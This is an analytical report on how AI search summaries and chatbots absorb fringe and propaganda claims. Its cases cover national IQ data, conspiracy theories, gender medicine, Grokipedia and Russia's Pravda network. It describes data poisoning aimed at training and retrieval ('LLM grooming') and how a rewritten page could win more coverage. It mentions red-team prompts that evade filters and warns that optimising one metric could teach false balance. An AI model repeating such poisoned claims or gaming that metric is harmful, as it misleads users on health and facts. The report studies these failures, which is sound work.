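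Hedges are also a clue to a speaker's expertise. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions and found that summarising removed conversational hedges and made formal ones relatively more prominent. Someone who says the equivalent of "I guess" and "sort of" sounds like an amateur. If a summary drops those phrases but keeps a formal "it is suggested that", the same person may sound like a professional, though the study did not test how readers judged the speakers.

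### Which pages the wording comes from

A citation gives no indication of how much the summary took from the page. Huang and colleagues estimated this by having a model split each summary into single factual statements. They divided the cited pages into their 100-word blocks, and another model estimated the probability that each block supported each statement. The average for page k in the answer to query q is p(q, k), and the average over all K cited pages is p̄(q). Their measure of unevenness, Equal Coverage, is:

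EC(q) = (1/K) × Σₖ |p(q, k) − p̄(q)|

If a summary cites four pages with averages of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.5 and EC is (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.1. A summary that drew equally on all its sources would score 0. AI Overviews scored 0.177 and GPT with search 0.164, so both drew on some of their sources much more than on others.

A second measure, Coverage Parity, tests whether the favoured pages have something in common. For each kind of page a in a set of kinds A, it averages the difference from p̄ over all queries, and then averages the sizes of those differences:

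CP = (1/|A|) × Σₐ |average of p(q, k) − p̄(q) for pages of kind a|

The differences for AI Overviews were:

| Kind of cited page | Difference from the average cited page (points) |
|---|---:|
| Encyclopedia | +5.0 |
| Government | −3.5 |
| Social media or forum | −22.1 |
| Other sites | +0.1 |
| Under 200 words | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +4.6 |
| Negative in tone | −13.8 |

Averaging the sizes of the first four gives a CP of about 7.7 points.

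The result for social media is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a summary gives every page it cites the same authority. Average coverage was about 45%, so a drop of 22.1 points means AI Overviews reflected social and forum pages roughly half as much as the others. A reader may see a Reddit thread among the links when most of the text's content comes from an encyclopedia. The low figure for pages with a negative tone suggests that summaries might also reflect less of the Alliance's article, which is a warning throughout.

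However, the figure for the whole social category is identical to the figure for Reddit alone, which comes from 149 pages, so it may not represent Facebook or Quora. Forum posts are also often short, and short pages of every kind had low coverage. In addition, the measure detects whether a page agrees with a summary, not whether the model copied from that page. An encyclopedia article will support many statements on its subject even if the model took them from somewhere else.

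In both search systems, pages with more causal language ("because", "therefore") and more words of certainty had more influence than average, while highly subjective pages had less. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can extract facts more easily from assertive, explanatory prose. The Alliance's own website would probably count among the "other sites", which had average coverage. In an afternoon, the Alliance could drop the capitals and the first person and write 900 calm words on how electrosmog lowers melatonin, in the style of an encyclopedia or a medical journal. The article would then have most of the features that go with high coverage, but it would be no more accurate. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues did not rate pages for accuracy or test rewritten versions.

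The nearest test comes from medicine. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information in hospital discharge notes, invented cases and social media posts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The models accepted false statements from doctors more often than those from social media, as Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for the way medical wording can make a claim seem credible. These models were not searching the web, and the texts differed in more than style. The social media posts contained popular health myths that were probably debunked in the models' training data, whereas the false details in the discharge notes were new. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a professional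 tone makes models more likely to accept a false claim.

### False balance

A summary can give a fringe claim authority without adopting it outright. It might tell the parent: "Reports conflict on whether electrosmog affects children's sleep. Some groups link it to lower melatonin, while others have found no effect." Each statement is defensible, but together they present one campaign with 14 sleep diaries as equal to the research on the other side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of kinds of bias in the news, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It traces the habit to journalists' well-meant instinct to give both sides and let readers decide, which works for opinions but goes wrong when the question has a factual answer.

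False balance depends on the summary leaving out the cues described above. The phrase "some groups" leaves out the Alliance's name, its lack of scientists and its discount on paint, while "others" hides the fact that the opposing source is a national health agency. Propagandists can benefit in the same way when a chatbot presents articles from the Pravda network as one side of conflicting reports.

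Researchers auditing chatbots' health answers looked particularly for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The experts also marked answers down for errors and omissions, and the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots give false balance.

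Summaries can also fail in the opposite direction, by hiding a dispute. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split answers into single claims and checked each claim against every retrieved page. Their first score is the share of claims that at least one page supports and at least one contradicts. Their second is the average, over all the claims, of:

contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

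On 100 contentious questions from Wan and colleagues' dataset, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-mini's answers were supported by one page but contradicted by at least one other. Asking for a balanced answer reduced this only to 50%. With Qwen3, a stronger request for balance made the score slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues treat a lower score as better, which is reasonable for questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. But the score does not measure which pages are reliable. Suppose that nine health agencies and the Alliance are among the results. The claim "Household radio waves do not affect sleep" has nine pages for it and one against, so it counts as in conflict, with a ratio of 0.1. "Some sources report an effect on sleep and others do not" can score a perfect 0, because a page needs to support only part of a claim to count as supporting it. A developer who trained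 a model to minimise this score could end up teaching it false balance. "Health agencies have found no effect, though one campaign group disagrees" would score just as well and represent the sources in proportion, but the formula does not favour it over the vaguer sentence.

A good summary therefore depends on the kind of conflict. It should report both views if informed people differ, and give the correct answer if a page is false or out of date. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash does this. The model responded appropriately to 36.2% of the questions on which opinions conflicted, and to 74.2% of those where some pages were outdated or wrong. When the researchers had it identify the kind of conflict before answering, the first figure rose to 73.3%, but the second only to 75.8%. Even when they supplied the correct category, the model mishandled about a fifth of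 the questions with outdated or false pages, since knowing that some page is wrong does not reveal which one. On the parent's question, the model would need to recognise that specialists largely agree, but the retrieved passages may have lost the names, credentials and funding details that could show this.

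## Documented cases: national IQ figures, conspiracy theories, gender medicine and Grokipedia

### National IQ figures

In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the revival of "race science", the claim that races differ in inborn intelligence. When he searched for the average IQ of various countries, Google's AI Overviews gave 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone, WIRED reported that October. The numbers came from Richard Lynn, a psychologist who died in 2023 and had called himself a "scientific racist". According to People of Color in Tech (2024), WIRED confirmed the finding and also found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot drew on Lynn's work.

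The figure for Sierra Leone, 45.07, is unusually low even for Lynn. In a paper that the blog Astral Codex Ten treats as typical of his results, the lowest estimate for any country is 60, for Malawi. Test makers scale IQ so that a reference population averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 45.07 would put the typical Sierra Leonean below all but about one in 8,000 people in that population. A reader who saw the figure in a table, next to a description of the people tested, might question the sample. Without that description, the reader has less reason to doubt the figure, and its two decimal places make it look carefully measured.

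Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published the dataset in 2002. They gathered IQ tests that other researchers had given to groups in various countries, or to emigrants and refugees from them, and used the results to calculate national averages. Some of the groups represented their countries poorly. The review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that Lynn and Vanhanen's figure for Equatorial Guinea was the average at a school in Spain for handicapped and brain-damaged children, and that they seem to have left out some higher-scoring African samples without justification. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, objects in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that some national samples contain too many children and rural people.

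*Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates flawed?* (Carl, 2025) recounts a 2010 debate in which the statistician Jelte Wicherts suggested that Lynn had excluded studies purely because their scores were high. Lynn replied that those studies had tested elites, such as private-school pupils. He put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa nearer 70, while Wicherts put it nearer 80. Lynn's objection to elite schools is reasonable, but Wicherts and his co-authors also found his selection methods "too unspecific to allow replication". Without a written rule, a researcher can exclude any high-scoring school as an exception while accepting low-scoring ones as typical.

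For some countries Lynn had no sample at all. In the last version before his death, he and David Becker filled each gap from the three neighbours with the longest shared borders that had an estimate:

estimate = (b₁ × IQ₁ + b₂ × IQ₂ + b₃ × IQ₃) / (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

Here b is the length of each border. If the borders were 600, 300 and 100 km long and the neighbours' figures were 70, 80 and 90, the country would get an IQ of 75 although nobody there had taken a test. (These numbers are invented.)

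Better sampling would not settle what the tests measure. Hope Not Hate's *What is race science?* (2024) argues that no test is free of cultural influence. Even puzzles without words often use paper or building blocks, which are less familiar in some places, and many tests have a time limit. Researchers still dispute whether Western IQ tests are valid in Africa, according to *Preliminary Testing of the English Version of the Adolescent Screener for Intelligence*, a 2026 study from Nigeria.

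Lynn's defenders concede some of these faults. Astral Codex Ten accepts that he often extrapolated from unrepresentative samples, but argues that low averages are to be expected where children go hungry, carry parasites and leave school early. On this view, Lynn's numbers are evidence against a purely genetic explanation of the gaps. School tests also show large differences between countries. *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence* (2016) converts fourth-grade pupils' results on an international test into IQ points, and gets 56 for Yemen and 113 for South Korea.

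*National IQs Are Valid*, by the blogger Cremieux, defends the figures at greater length. Cremieux compared the figures that Lynn had estimated from neighbouring countries in 2002 with later estimates for the same 102 countries. The two sets correlated at 0.90, and Lynn's figures were on average 1.47 points too high. Cremieux rejects the obvious objection that the later estimates may rest largely on the same studies, but also compares Lynn's full list with a separate set of data, the World Bank's scores for school learning. Those correlated at 0.83, and Lynn's figures for sub-Saharan Africa were about five points too low.

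This is decent evidence that pupils in poorer countries do worse on tests, which few of Lynn's critics deny. It is much weaker evidence for any one country's IQ figure. If national averages have a standard deviation of 12 points and we treat the World Bank's scores as the truth, a correlation of 0.83 leaves a typical error of 12 × √(1 − 0.83²), or about 6.7 points, and the estimates for roughly a third of countries would be off by more than that. The figures also change over time. Lyman Stone, a critic of the estimates, notes that Singapore's rose from 97 to 123 in the national IQ database, and suggests enormous margins of error as one explanation.

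Special
ist bodies and journals have mostly sided with the critics. The European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association (EHBEA), of which Sear was president in 2025, advised researchers in a 2020 statement not to use the data. In 2024 *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted a paper on IQ and infectious disease because it relied on Lynn's figures, as Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) reported. Its authors admitted some of the flaws but stood by their conclusions. Thomas Sherratt, whose own paper used the same data, reached the same conclusions with school-test results. He still wanted a "public health warning" on the dataset that readers would see whenever they opened his paper, but a summary that copied only a number would omit it.

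Restricting AI search to academic journals would not have solved the problem. Sear has listed 174 studies that use the dataset. She wrote to 18 journals about such papers, and by late 2025 her complaints had led to two retractions, Retraction Watch reported. Checking whether scholars cite Lynn would not have solved it either, because many do.

Google said that it wanted to link to good pages, but that the web may not offer much "high quality" material for some searches, according to *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article in Scientific American. It had explained the rock-eating answer in a similar way. Critics of national IQ figures rarely publish their own, but their criticisms were online and support a good answer, that no reliable figure for Sierra Leone exists and the one in circulation comes from a disputed dataset. The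 system needed to look for pages about the dataset as well as pages containing a number. WIRED reported what Google displayed in October 2024, and the same searches may well produce something else now.

### Chemtrails and 15-minute cities

Conspiracy theories usually have more rebuttals online than national IQ tables do, because journalists and scientists write pages to answer them. In *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared an old theory, about "chemtrails", with a newer one, about the "15-minute city". Since the 1990s, believers in chemtrails have held that the trails behind aircraft are part of a large programme to change the weather or climate. The 15-minute city began as an urban planning idea in which people live close to the things they need, but conspiracy theorists reinterpret it as a global elite's scheme to monitor and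 control residents.

For one week in January 2026, the team collected the first page of Google results for two kinds of query on each subject. One kind used general wording, such as "15-minute cities". The other reflected believers' wording, such as "15 minute city segregation", with examples taken from open forums and Google Trends. *Searching for the Truth?* (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on weather modification, explains that believers have also taken over "geoengineering", scientists' word for deliberately altering the climate. A searcher can therefore use a scientific term and still get campaigners' pages.

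Queries in believers' wording produced noticeably different summaries, especially for less familiar versions of a theory. Most summaries for those queries still rejected the conspiracy theory, and the ones about chemtrails seldom mentioned it. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the AI Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The ordinary search results for believers' queries included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories, so someone who skipped the summary could have found worse material below it.

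How serious the 12.5% figure is depends on what those summaries said. The article quotes the answer to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", which explains the two planning ideas and ends by noting that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The summary does not identify these critics, so a reader can't tell whether they are privacy lawyers or people who expect the council to lock residents in. But sensors and cameras in "smart cities" raise real questions about surveillance, and the query asked about control. The statement that the summaries "actively promoted" conspiratorial beliefs suggests something worse than this answer, which is false balance at most. The article also doesn't give the number of summaries behind the percentage.

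Many of the rejections did little more than label a theory "misinformation", but Kasianenko and colleagues argue that readers need the facts and reasoning that refute it. A label alone will probably not persuade someone who already suspects a cover-up. One summary also linked to an Amazon page for a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. The team found that AI Overviews tended to feature more commercial results. A retailer's page can present a fringe book under a familiar, trusted name.

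A Google spokesperson replied that most AI Overviews are accurate and that the company uses mistakes to improve them. The spokesperson also said that AI Overviews, like traditional search, look for web content that matches "the words in your query", which is how a query with loaded wording can bring up similarly loaded pages.

Kasianenko and colleagues take the chemtrails findings as proof that Google can build effective safeguards. After researchers criticised the company over chemtrails in 2015, it demoted the worst search results. Such safeguards may explain the findings, but chemtrails have also attracted three decades of rebuttals, which a summary could draw on without any special safeguard. The difference matters for a new theory, because Google could extend a safeguard to it within days, whereas rebuttals take time to write.

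### Gender medicine

Fringe sources are harder to identify in gender medicine. *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* (Anna Beers, 2025) examines AI Overviews for people looking into medical transition. Three of Beers's searches show how a summary's wording can differ from that of the page it cites.

| Query | What the AI Overview stated | Page cited for it |
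|---|---|---|
| "long-term effects of transitioning" | Possible mood swings, anxiety and depression | American College of Pediatricians, "Transgender Interventions Harm Children" |
| "how many trans people detransition" | The rate is thought to be low, but there is "no definitive consensus" | Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, "Accurate Transition Regret and Detransition Rates Are Unknown" |
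| "is my child trans or confused" | Do not rush to label a child as trans without professional guidance | Unleash the Gospel, "How to Love Your Gender-Confused Child" |

(To detransition is to stop identifying as transgender after a transition.) In each case, readers can tell the page's position from its title, but not from the sentence in the summary.

The names of the first two groups are much less informative. The American College of Pediatricians describes itself as a national organisation of paediatricians and other health professionals. Its name is easily confused with that of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for paediatricians in the United States, which has long supported the care that the College opposes. Beers reports that the College promotes conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Society for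 Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM) presents itself as a group of clinicians and researchers concerned about weak evidence for treating young people. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, calls it a "key hub of anti-LGBTQ+ pseudoscience". Both descriptions are useful to readers, but a link with a short title doesn't include them.

Specialists disagree about the medical treatment of minors. The Cass Review, commissioned by England's National Health Service and published in 2024, judged the evidence for puberty blockers and hormones in under-18s to be weak. Major American medical associations have supported access to them. This dispute lends no support to conversion therapy, but it does make "fringe" a doubtful label to apply to everyone who criticises the evidence.

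Beers argues that the summary manufactured doubt about what she describes as the consensus that few people detransition, although the summary began by stating that the rate is thought to be low. Her stronger point is that the only source for the qualification was SEGM's own article. The summary went on to describe individual studies and then criticise their methods. She defines disinformation partly by whether a group's peers have rejected its views and partly by whether its values oppose transgender people's self-determination. The second test can help explain why a group publishes something, but a group with hostile values may still be right about a gap in the data. A better summary would have reported the usual low estimates, named SEGM as a critic of them and stated its position.

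The summary also cited three peer-reviewed articles. SEGM had paid the open-access fees for two of them, and one of the three had an author whose only listed affiliation was SEGM. Many funders pay such fees for ordinary reasons, to make an article free to read, and the payment does not make the findings wrong. But a search system can use the full text of a free article, while a paywall may hide the text of a rival one. A group with money can therefore make the papers it likes more visible without changing their content. When a summary reports only the finding, readers don't see the sponsor's name, which could help them judge the paper's credibility.

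To check whether her first query was a fluke, Beers tried 20 more searches about the rate of detransition. Google wrote a summary for 18 of them, and all 18 cited sources with current or past SEGM sponsorship. These summaries were not a random sample, because Beers chose the searches herself and they presumably resembled one another. If they had been random, the true share of summaries on the subject citing such sources would very probably be above 85%, since 0.85¹⁸ is about 0.05. Even so, 18 out of 18 is hard to dismiss as bad luck. The details of the answers were much less stable, with "detransition rate" and "detransition rates" producing different percentages and sources.

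In the third search, the summary made a page seem milder than it was. Of the eight sources cited, six mostly supported children's right to identify as transgender, and two came from Christian organisations that oppose it. One of those two, an article from Unleash the Gospel, describes a child who identifies as transgender as "steeped in lies" and recommends a therapist with a Christian perspective to reverse the identification. The summary cited it for advice to see a therapist who specialises in gender identity, nearly the opposite kind. Many parents would find that advice sensible, though Beers objects that it treats a child's identity as something a third party must verify. The link is probably the greater risk, because a worried parent who likes the advice and clicks for more will arrive at a page urging them to suppress the child's identity.

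That parent might not have chosen the loaded wording, either. When someone typed "is my child trans", Google's autocomplete offered "is my child trans or confused". Supporters of transgender people rarely use the phrase "gender confusion", which appears on both Christian pages. Other searchers choose slanted wording themselves. Beers cites work by Francesca Tripodi and Aashka Dave which found that opponents of abortion tend to choose searches that bring up anti-abortion sites, some of them misleading. That research covered ordinary search results, and Beers calls for further studies of how a searcher's beliefs affect the AI summary.

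Google wrote in 2024 that it had "strong guardrails in place" for subjects such as health, but they evidently did not exclude these pages in the spring of 2025. The guardrails may have been designed to catch dangerous medical instructions, and advice to consult a professional would pass almost any such filter.

### Grokipedia

In the cases so far, the AI Overview cited the disputed page or one that reproduced its data. A fringe claim can also reach an AI answer through an encyclopedia. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia written by xAI's AI model. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that its articles cited extremist and conspiracy sites, including Stormfront, the neo-Nazi site that once topped Google's results on the Holocaust. Other AI systems cite Grokipedia. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that one analysis estimated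 its pages had appeared in about 356,000 citations, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

Suppose a Grokipedia article on radio waves cites the Quiet Air Alliance for the claim about melatonin, and a chatbot answers the parent from that article and links to it. The parent has to click twice to find the Alliance's name, and will probably stop at the encyclopedia. A model has rewritten the claim at each step, and each rewrite could have dropped a qualifier such as "we believe". A filter that rates domains would check Grokipedia's rating but not the Alliance's. The encyclopedia format also helps, since Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews reflected encyclopedia pages more than the average cited page.

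Corrections may not spread the same way. Grokipedia appears not to have updated any articles between April 24, 2026 and late August, when Klonick and DiResta wrote. It had once taken about three minutes to decide on a typical suggested edit. But an analysis of more than 34,000 of its pages found no accepted or rejected edits in over three months, while more than 13,000 suggestions awaited review. Its articles still described the actor Vincent Pastore as alive and SpaceX as privately held. If a journal had retracted a study in May, Grokipedia would have continued to present it as sound. People reading a chatbot's answer had no sign that its source was no longer being updated.

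Many of the 356,000 citations probably support harmless facts about films or footballers, and the estimate comes without a total number of answers to compare it with. The Cornell finding also covers only the step from fringe sources to Grokipedia, while the citation count covers the step from Grokipedia to chatbot answers. To show that a false claim passed through both steps, a researcher would have to find it in a chatbot's answer, in the Grokipedia article the answer links to, and in that article's fringe source.

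Companies can also close such a route suddenly and without announcing it. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit supplied a steady 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers until August 7, 2026, then averaged 0.52% between August 14 and 17. The decline began the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that change caused it. A similar change could remove Grokipedia from most answers or double its share, and users would be unlikely to notice either.

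### What single cases can show about frequency

Beers's comparison of a summary with its source is more useful than many larger tables because a screenshot with the cited page attached lets others see how a company's safeguards failed. In the IQ case, three companies' systems drew on the same dataset, so the fault was not limited to Google.

These cases don't show how often AI summaries repeat fringe claims, because people publish the failures they find and seldom the searches that went well. Suppose only one summary in 1,000 on sensitive subjects repeats a fringe claim. A researcher who tries 50 searches has about a 5% chance of finding one. If 100 researchers and journalists each try 50, the chance that at least one of them finds one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99%. We would therefore expect much the same steady supply of alarming screenshots whether the problem were rare or common.

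A finding about one system also may not hold for another. Tech Policy Press' *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* documents Copilot repeating climate denial in 2024. The author was in Sweden and could not use AI Overviews there, but judged it "safe to say" that they had the same shortcoming. This may have been right, though Google and Microsoft use different indexes, models and filters.

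Audits with a fixed set of searches are better for measuring rates because they count the good answers too. The 12.5% from Kasianenko and colleagues is a true rate, but only for their own queries about one theory in one week. An audit by ADM+S, the Australian centre that republished their article, covered more than 17,000 Google results on political and news subjects between April and June 2025. An audit of that size can measure how often summaries appear, but someone still has to read each summary and check its sources to find out how many repeat a fringe claim.

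An overall rate would also hide rare queries, such as those about Sierra Leone's average IQ, even though Lynn's figure may have reached a large share of the people who asked in October 2024. A useful study would take loaded queries from real search logs, run each one several times, and report the results by subject.

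## Propaganda and self-promotion written for AI search

The groups in those cases wrote mainly for people, but other publishers seem to write for AI systems. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign information operations, exposed it in February 2024. The sites copy articles from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, use software to translate them into dozens of languages, and produce no journalism of their own.

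The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) proposed that the network's content is intended for machines. The project, an American nonprofit that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models will be trained on it or retrieve it. Its main evidence is that the sites hardly work for people. They had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, but published 3,474 articles in two days that January. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

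This is suggestive, but a contractor paid per article might build much the same thing. The American Sunlight Project itself offers two other motives, saturating the web and making a claim seem to come from many places. It also counts the network's start in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, as evidence of grooming. But a footnote in the same report puts the founding in early 2022, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* gives April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Better evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". However, Dougan is known for a different network, made up of fake local news sites.

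The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is also less reliable than it looks. The American Sunlight Project counted articles on ten of the 97 sites for 48 hours each, in January and February 2025, and extrapolated from that sample. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles counted. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, estimated about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, rising to as many as 23,000 a day in May. At 6,000 a day, the total for 2024 would be about 2.2 million. Both totals are estimates of what the network published, and an AI system may have used very little of it.

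### Two routes into an answer

A page can influence an AI answer through the model's training data or through a search system that retrieves the page when someone asks a question. Training is slow and leaves no link to the page. Retrieval can work within hours of publication, and the answer usually links to the page. A company can stop retrieving a site as soon as it notices the problem, but removing what a model has already learned may require expensive retraining.

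*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined how propaganda can reach AI models through their training data. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up about one page in 50,000. DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly skew" future answers. That seems too confident, though a small number of pages could matter on a subject that few other pages cover.

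The lab also tested whether a model had memorised Russian propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test found no memorisation for a site from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so models do not necessarily memorise archived text. The lab could not test the Pravda network's own articles, because most of them appeared after Llama's training data ended. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true, since it may have learned the rebuttals too.

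Some developers filter out such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that excludes domains it identifies as under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network. But a domain filter can miss copies and citations on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, in 44 languages. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and AI search often retrieves it, so a claim that gets into an article there can reach AI systems through both training and search.

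### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on the network's material in early 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated false claims 33% of the time. The test covered 15 false claims, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reported that 33.55% of answers repeated a claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Those percentages fit 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, which would mean three questions per claim for each chatbot.

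Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

The choice of questions largely determines such a figure. The team's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists the links for each question, which add up as follows:

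| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Broad claims that the press has debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The audit included broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. The broad questions produced no Pravda links. On three of the specific questions, Copilot linked to a Pravda site in all eight attempts, while eight of the 13 questions produced no Pravda links from any chatbot. The 416 answers therefore contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests, and replacing one question could have changed the 8% figure by about two percentage points.

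Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard's scoring mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In NewsGuard's June 2024 audit of another Russian operation, 152 of 570 answers contained explicit disinformation and 29 more repeated a claim with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. NewsGuard's headline figure of 31.75% includes both groups, and would have been 26.7% without the disclaimed answers. If disclaimers were equally common in the 2025 audit, leaving them out would lower its 33% to about 28%.

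That still leaves a large gap, and the choice of claims cannot explain all of it. Even if all 21 supporting answers in Alyukov and colleagues' study had come from the questions adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were not in the later study, and some of them may have done much worse. NewsGuard also describes its audits as "red-teaming", which means trying to provoke failures, and Alyukov and colleagues say that it used prompts designed to evade safety filters. Their own versions were plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Because NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, outsiders can't divide up the rest of the gap. (NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for blocking false claims, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem, though not necessarily wrong results.)

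The 33% is best read as a failure rate under pressure, on claims NewsGuard picked because the network was spreading them. The 5% comes from a gentler test of four leading chatbots. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would see Pravda's claims, which is probably much less often.

### What the answers did with Pravda's pages

A link to a propaganda site does no harm if the answer explains what the site is. Four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, ten presented the Pravda pages as part of "conflicting reports", ten called the claim unverified, and nine associated the claim with disinformation outlets or campaigns. Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

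The ten "conflicting reports" are the most worrying of the 30 because they are a clear case of false balance. A reader would think that journalists disagree about whether the United States is building bioweapons in Armenia. Calling a claim "unverified" is better, but the same word could describe an honest local newspaper's scoop.

Counting links to Pravda sites can also miss answers that support false claims. Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet it supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the study's 21 failures.

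### When the propagandist makes the void

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda pages should have turned up on all kinds of questions, but the links appeared almost only on narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets had not covered. The network also copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, so it does not appear to be targeting gaps in coverage.

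This is decent evidence against the training route, since a model that had learned the network's view of the war would probably repeat it on broad questions too. It is much weaker evidence against grooming by retrieval. A publisher that floods the web will do best on subjects where it has no competition, even if it never sought them out. If grooming includes publishing pages for AI systems to retrieve, a Pravda link in an answer to an obscure question is a small success for the network. Riddle Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, also sees no contradiction between the two audits, because disinformation can thrive on obscure subjects until somebody rebuts it.

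The contrast between data voids and grooming is even less clear when propagandists create the void themselves. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how Russian state media claimed that a January 2025 strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military denied that any such instructor existed. No reliable outlet had written about him before, and the name had been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story as fact. The same people invented the subject and supplied the first pages about it, so both terms apply to this case.

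The distinction still affects which remedies could work. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids in advance. That could work for the rumour about laboratories in Armenia, which has circulated for a while, but nobody could have rebutted the death of Jepp Hansen, an invented person, before the story appeared. For the first hours or days, a good answer would depend on detecting that every report of the death traces back to Russian state media.

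The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, tested language models with questions based on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

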